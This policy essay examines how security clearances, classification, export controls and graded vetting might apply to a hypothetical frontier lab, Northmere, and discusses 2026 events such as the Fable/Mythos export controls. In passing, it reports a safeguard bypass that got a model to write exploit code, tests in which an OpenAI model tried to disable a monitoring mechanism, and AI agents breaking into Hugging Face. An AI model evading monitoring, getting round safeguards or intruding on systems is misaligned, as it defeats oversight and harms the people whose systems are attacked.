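The same reasoning justifies protecting Northmere's training methods, which would be even harder to keep secret. Harris and Harris note that one expert can explain a valuable technique to another in ten minutes. A rival may also discover the technique independently, and a Chinese lab could publish it while Northmere's staff were still forbidden to discuss it.

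Officials who test the model with secret questions about hacking can classify the questions and any results that would reveal them, but not the results of a test that Northmere designed and ran itself. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a model's answer about bomb design could count as Restricted Data even if nobody involved had ever worked for the government.

There are three ways around the ownership condition. The simplest is a contract under which Northmere trains a model for the government. A president could also rewrite the order, since the condition is a presidential rule. The new order would govern what officials classify, but it would not clearly bind people who had never signed a nondisclosure agreement. Congress could also create an AI version of Restricted Data.

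Such a law would fail the consent test for bounded secrecy and invite lawsuits. The *Progressive* injunction is a weak precedent for it, and Northmere's investors might argue that the Fifth Amendment entitles them to compensation if secrecy destroys the value of their investment.

### Finding a sponsor

Northmere needs nobody's permission to look at its own weights, so its main business gives an agency no reason to sponsor it for a clearance. If the Energy Department hired the company to train a second model on secret simulation data, Northmere's staff would need access to those data, and the department could sponsor a clearance. That clearance would cover the work for the department but not the chatbot. Northmere also could not use it to get all 2,000 employees cleared, because the contract would not require that many.

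To bring the whole lab into the NISP by contract, the government would have to buy the development of Northmere's main model. Harris and Harris doubt it could afford this for the industry. In 2025 the largest cloud companies planned to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI. That is nearly a fifth of the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Harris and Harris suggest that the government pay for security and oversight while private investors keep the profits from any model that is safe to sell.

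### Gulf investors

Several frontier labs have foreign governments among their investors. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and a company backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund has invested in xAI.

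None of this would automatically disqualify a lab. If an Abu Dhabi fund owned 3 percent of Northmere, DCSA might accept a board resolution, or a security control agreement if the fund could appoint a director. The law that bars companies controlled by a foreign government from the most sensitive contracts should not apply to such a small stake.

A small shareholder can have great influence over a company that constantly needs money. Semafor reports that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, and that one investor described the company as balancing between growing too fast and going bankrupt. If Northmere expected to need another $10 billion within a year, it might give weight to the wishes of a fund that could provide it. DCSA would have to examine data center deals and promises of future investment as well as shareholder votes.

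Anthropic first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, but later accepted it. Clearance rules would give labs a financial reason to refuse such money, because each new foreign state that bought shares would trigger another review.

### Researchers from other countries

Most employees need citizenship to get a personnel clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure doesn't measure how many of a lab's researchers would be ineligible, because many people born abroad have become American citizens and some Americans studied abroad. The estimate also covers leading researchers across the country, including professors, and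 labs don't publish their own figures.

The type of rule matters too. A permanent resident with a green card is not a citizen and so cannot normally get a clearance. Export controls treat most permanent residents like citizens and restrict people on temporary visas. Suppose that 420 of Northmere's 600 researchers, or 70 percent, were born or educated abroad, and that they divide as follows:

| Status of the 420 researchers | Number | Eligible for a clearance | Free of export limits on foreign staff |
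|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 180 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent residents | 110 | Normally no | Yes |
| Temporary visa holders | 130 | Normally no | No |

With these invented numbers, a clearance requirement would exclude 240 people, or 40 percent of the research staff. Export controls would affect 130 people, and only if they worked with controlled technology.

Harris and Harris would "aggressively" expand Limited Access Authorizations, the existing exception for foreigners with rare skills. But giving them to 240 researchers at one company would turn the exception into the normal way of hiring.

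The 180 citizens could also face difficulties. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence pressures people with relatives or property in China, including American citizens. That is a reason to ask about such ties, but it could easily lead managers to distrust anyone with a Chinese name. Clinton's 1995 order forbids discrimination by national origin in clearance decisions. Just Security points to the arms export rules as a useful model. For some transfers to foreign companies, those rules direct the company to consider an employee's travel, contacts and business ties instead of nationality alone.

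Strict rules could also send talent abroad. China recruits top researchers even if they have no ties to the country, according to Just Security. Harris and Harris expect many researchers to accept surveillance and remote offices because they see their work as a calling. That may be true of researchers who can get a clearance, but those whom the rules exclude don't have that choice.

### Selling a model with secret weights

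A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret, and many already do. The weights stay on the company's servers, and customers send questions and receive answers.

Serving the model to the public would be much harder if the weights were classified. The government normally keeps computers with classified information off the public internet, but Northmere's servers have to handle requests from the public. The company would need a guarded connection that releases the model's answers but not its weights. Agencies use such connections between their own networks, but not for a product with millions of users.

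Limiting the amount of data that leaves the servers would only partly protect the model from theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day of about four kilobytes each, or about 400 gigabytes in total. A spy who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 250 days to copy the whole model. Northmere might well detect this, but it would have to examine the answers as well as count them.

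AI companies often sell their models through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under facility clearances, each provider that held a copy of the weights would need cleared staff and approved computers to handle it, and copies in ordinary data centers abroad would probably have to be deleted.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not keep the model's abilities secret, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The June memorandum lists malicious distillation among the threats that agencies should help companies resist.

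Officials could avoid most of these difficulties by classifying only unreleased models and declassifying each one when it goes on sale. But Northmere would then need the government's permission for every new product, and a slow decision, whatever the reason, would help its rivals.

### The load on inspectors

DCSA has trouble reviewing the companies it already oversees, but frontier labs would add few sites. Ten labs with ten offices and data centers each would add 100 facilities to the roughly 12,500 the agency oversees now. If DCSA reviewed each new facility four times a year, it would have to complete 400 more reviews annually, about 9 percent of the number it completed in fiscal 2025.

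A lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of inspectors. An inspector who can check a safe or an office network may not know how to tell whether someone could copy model weights from a cluster of 100,000 chips. The usual rate of one visit every two or three years is also too slow, because a lab could train, sell and replace several models between inspections.

Extending the rules to suppliers would add to the burden, because builders, chip designers and cloud companies would also come under review, and some would need their own clearances. Harris and Harris want components for the most secure data centers to get the same protection as parts for fighter jets, and say that some parts have no supplier outside China.

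### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that the government could restrict a private model without classifying anything. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

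At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

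The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China and does not publish them. The letters can cover foreign staff because the deemed export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

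The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two new steps by the department. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, when an earlier rule had covered only weights. It also treated remote use as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

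How much danger Fable posed is also disputed. Anthropic says less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. The government never published its evidence. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That worry applies more strongly to Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

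Anthropic and the government then negotiated. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. On June 26, Lutnick sent a letter allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not restore access to Fable, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the public one. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

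Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that exports of the models no longer needed a license, "including deemed export." In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks. The company had already trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for official research. Fable became available again on July 1.

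Bargaining ended the episode after 18 days, before any court ruled on its legality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A company in that position has strong reasons to settle. Anthropic said it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

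By the tests for bounded secrecy, this power is worse than classification in several ways. It needs no consent and no government ownership, and the order itself was private. But the controls did not oblige anyone to stay silent, and Anthropic published its objections the same evening. The government stayed involved after it lifted the controls. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes how little outsiders knew about the "trusted partner" program.

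### Three ways to secure a lab

Northmere could clear its whole business, clear only a separate unit, or vet people according to what they can reach.

| | Clear the whole lab | Clear a separate unit | Graded vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes secret by law | The main model and its training methods | Government data and models trained on them | Nothing new, though export controls cover some information |
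| New legal power needed | Yes, or a contract for the main model | No | Not for a company's own checks |
| Researchers excluded for lack of citizenship | About 240 of 600 | Only from the unit | None automatically; up to 130 might need licenses for certain tasks |
| Public sales | Only with official approval | Continue | Continue |
| Main weakness | Loses talent and time | Leaves the main model as exposed as before | Gives vetted employees few rights |

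On paper, clearing the whole lab would protect the most material. But clearances don't always stop a determined insider, as Snowden showed, and the rules were not written for computers that serve the public. Harris and Harris also warn that security measures slow research, and that falling behind China would be as bad as having secrets stolen by it. Whether they are right depends on how much of Northmere's work China is already getting. If spies are taking everything, Northmere would be better off working more slowly and keeping its secrets.

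A separate unit, which would adapt Northmere's finished model for secret tasks, is the easiest to set up because contractors already work this way. Government laboratories have similar arrangements. CSIS reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. It also warns that someone stealing commercial AI secrets from such a laboratory could be mistaken for a nuclear weapons spy and provoke a much stronger response than the theft deserved.

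The unit would do little to reduce the danger that worries Harris and Harris, because the parent would still train the main model under ordinary security. Northmere could move its most advanced research into the unit, but hundreds of its researchers would then lose access to that research.

Just Security recommends graded vetting. Companies that handle export-controlled technology already use technology control plans, which set out who may see which material, how the company protects that material, and how it trains and screens staff. Most of Northmere's employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face checks modeled on the clearance guidelines.

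An AI lab would have to add a record of employees' questions and the model's answers to the usual plan. An aircraft company can tell who saw controlled technology from a log of who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was in no file. Some people would still need licenses, each with its own application. Arms export rules set a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese citizens, so Northmere would probably keep them away from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

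The proposed Security Level 5 (SL5) standard applies the same idea with much stronger protection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* traces the term to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report. SL5 means security that could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A task force hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is drafting the standard, and IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists separate groups for machines, networks, software, suppliers and personnel. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Employees would repeat screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. For the most sensitive jobs, a lab could rely on government investigations or build a private vetting system, though the task force has not settled whether the private option would be good enough.

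Graded vetting seems the best fit for a private company in a democracy, because it limits both the number of people affected and the burden on each. Its weak point is the lack of recourse for someone who fails. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, but a Northmere researcher who failed a company check would have no right to either. California law gives job applicants some protection, including the right to request a copy of certain background reports. Just Security suggests that Congress could override parts of such laws for sensitive AI jobs, and that the government could withhold counterintelligence information and send the lab only a recommendation. Harris and Harris would also protect labs from lawsuits when they dismiss people over vetting results.

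A researcher could then lose her job because of information that neither she nor her employer had seen. William Greene was in much the same position in 1953, although he did appear before a board. Congress could fix this by giving lab employees the same hearings as contractor staff whenever a decision rests on government information.

### The OpenAI dismissals and published research

Labs already restrict what their researchers may tell outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what they had disclosed.

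The researchers said the company had put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

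Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. The case does show that a lab can dismiss a researcher over a disclosure without using secrecy law, and the researchers feared that the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If the material had been classified, the three could have faced prosecution as well. But the government would have had to state in advance which information was secret, and a cleared employee can ask an official when in doubt.

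Classification would keep much more research from the public. Harris and Harris support their warnings about uncontrollable AI with published tests by Apollo Research, an outside group, in which an OpenAI model sometimes tried to switch off what it had been led to believe was a monitoring mechanism. If Northmere's main model were classified, officials would have to approve such a paper before publication. If they withheld one to avoid embarrassment, readers would never know. Clearing only a separate unit would leave the parent company free to publish, though perhaps not about its most capable systems.

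### Outside evaluators and foreign regulators

METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed it. At a fully cleared lab, METR's staff would have needed clearances and a sponsor to start work, and official approval to publish. Large evaluators might manage this, but a university group with foreign students probably couldn't.

Graded vetting would let more outsiders in. Northmere could give evaluators access to a model through a monitored connection without sharing the weights. The export rules would still apply if a foreign tester extracted controlled information from the model, and Northmere would need a plan for that before the test began.

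American control has already affected foreign governments. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers got access. The White House's stated reason was "because they're American companies." In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited press reports that the White House had backed down.

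If the weights were classified, Britain would be among the countries most likely to keep access, since it and the United States have long shared secrets. Regulators elsewhere would have a harder time. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Northmere could give the Commission's experts an ordinary account to query the model, but it would need Washington's permission to hand over classified code or weights. If the experts asked for these and Washington did not give permission, the company might have to stop selling the model in Europe.
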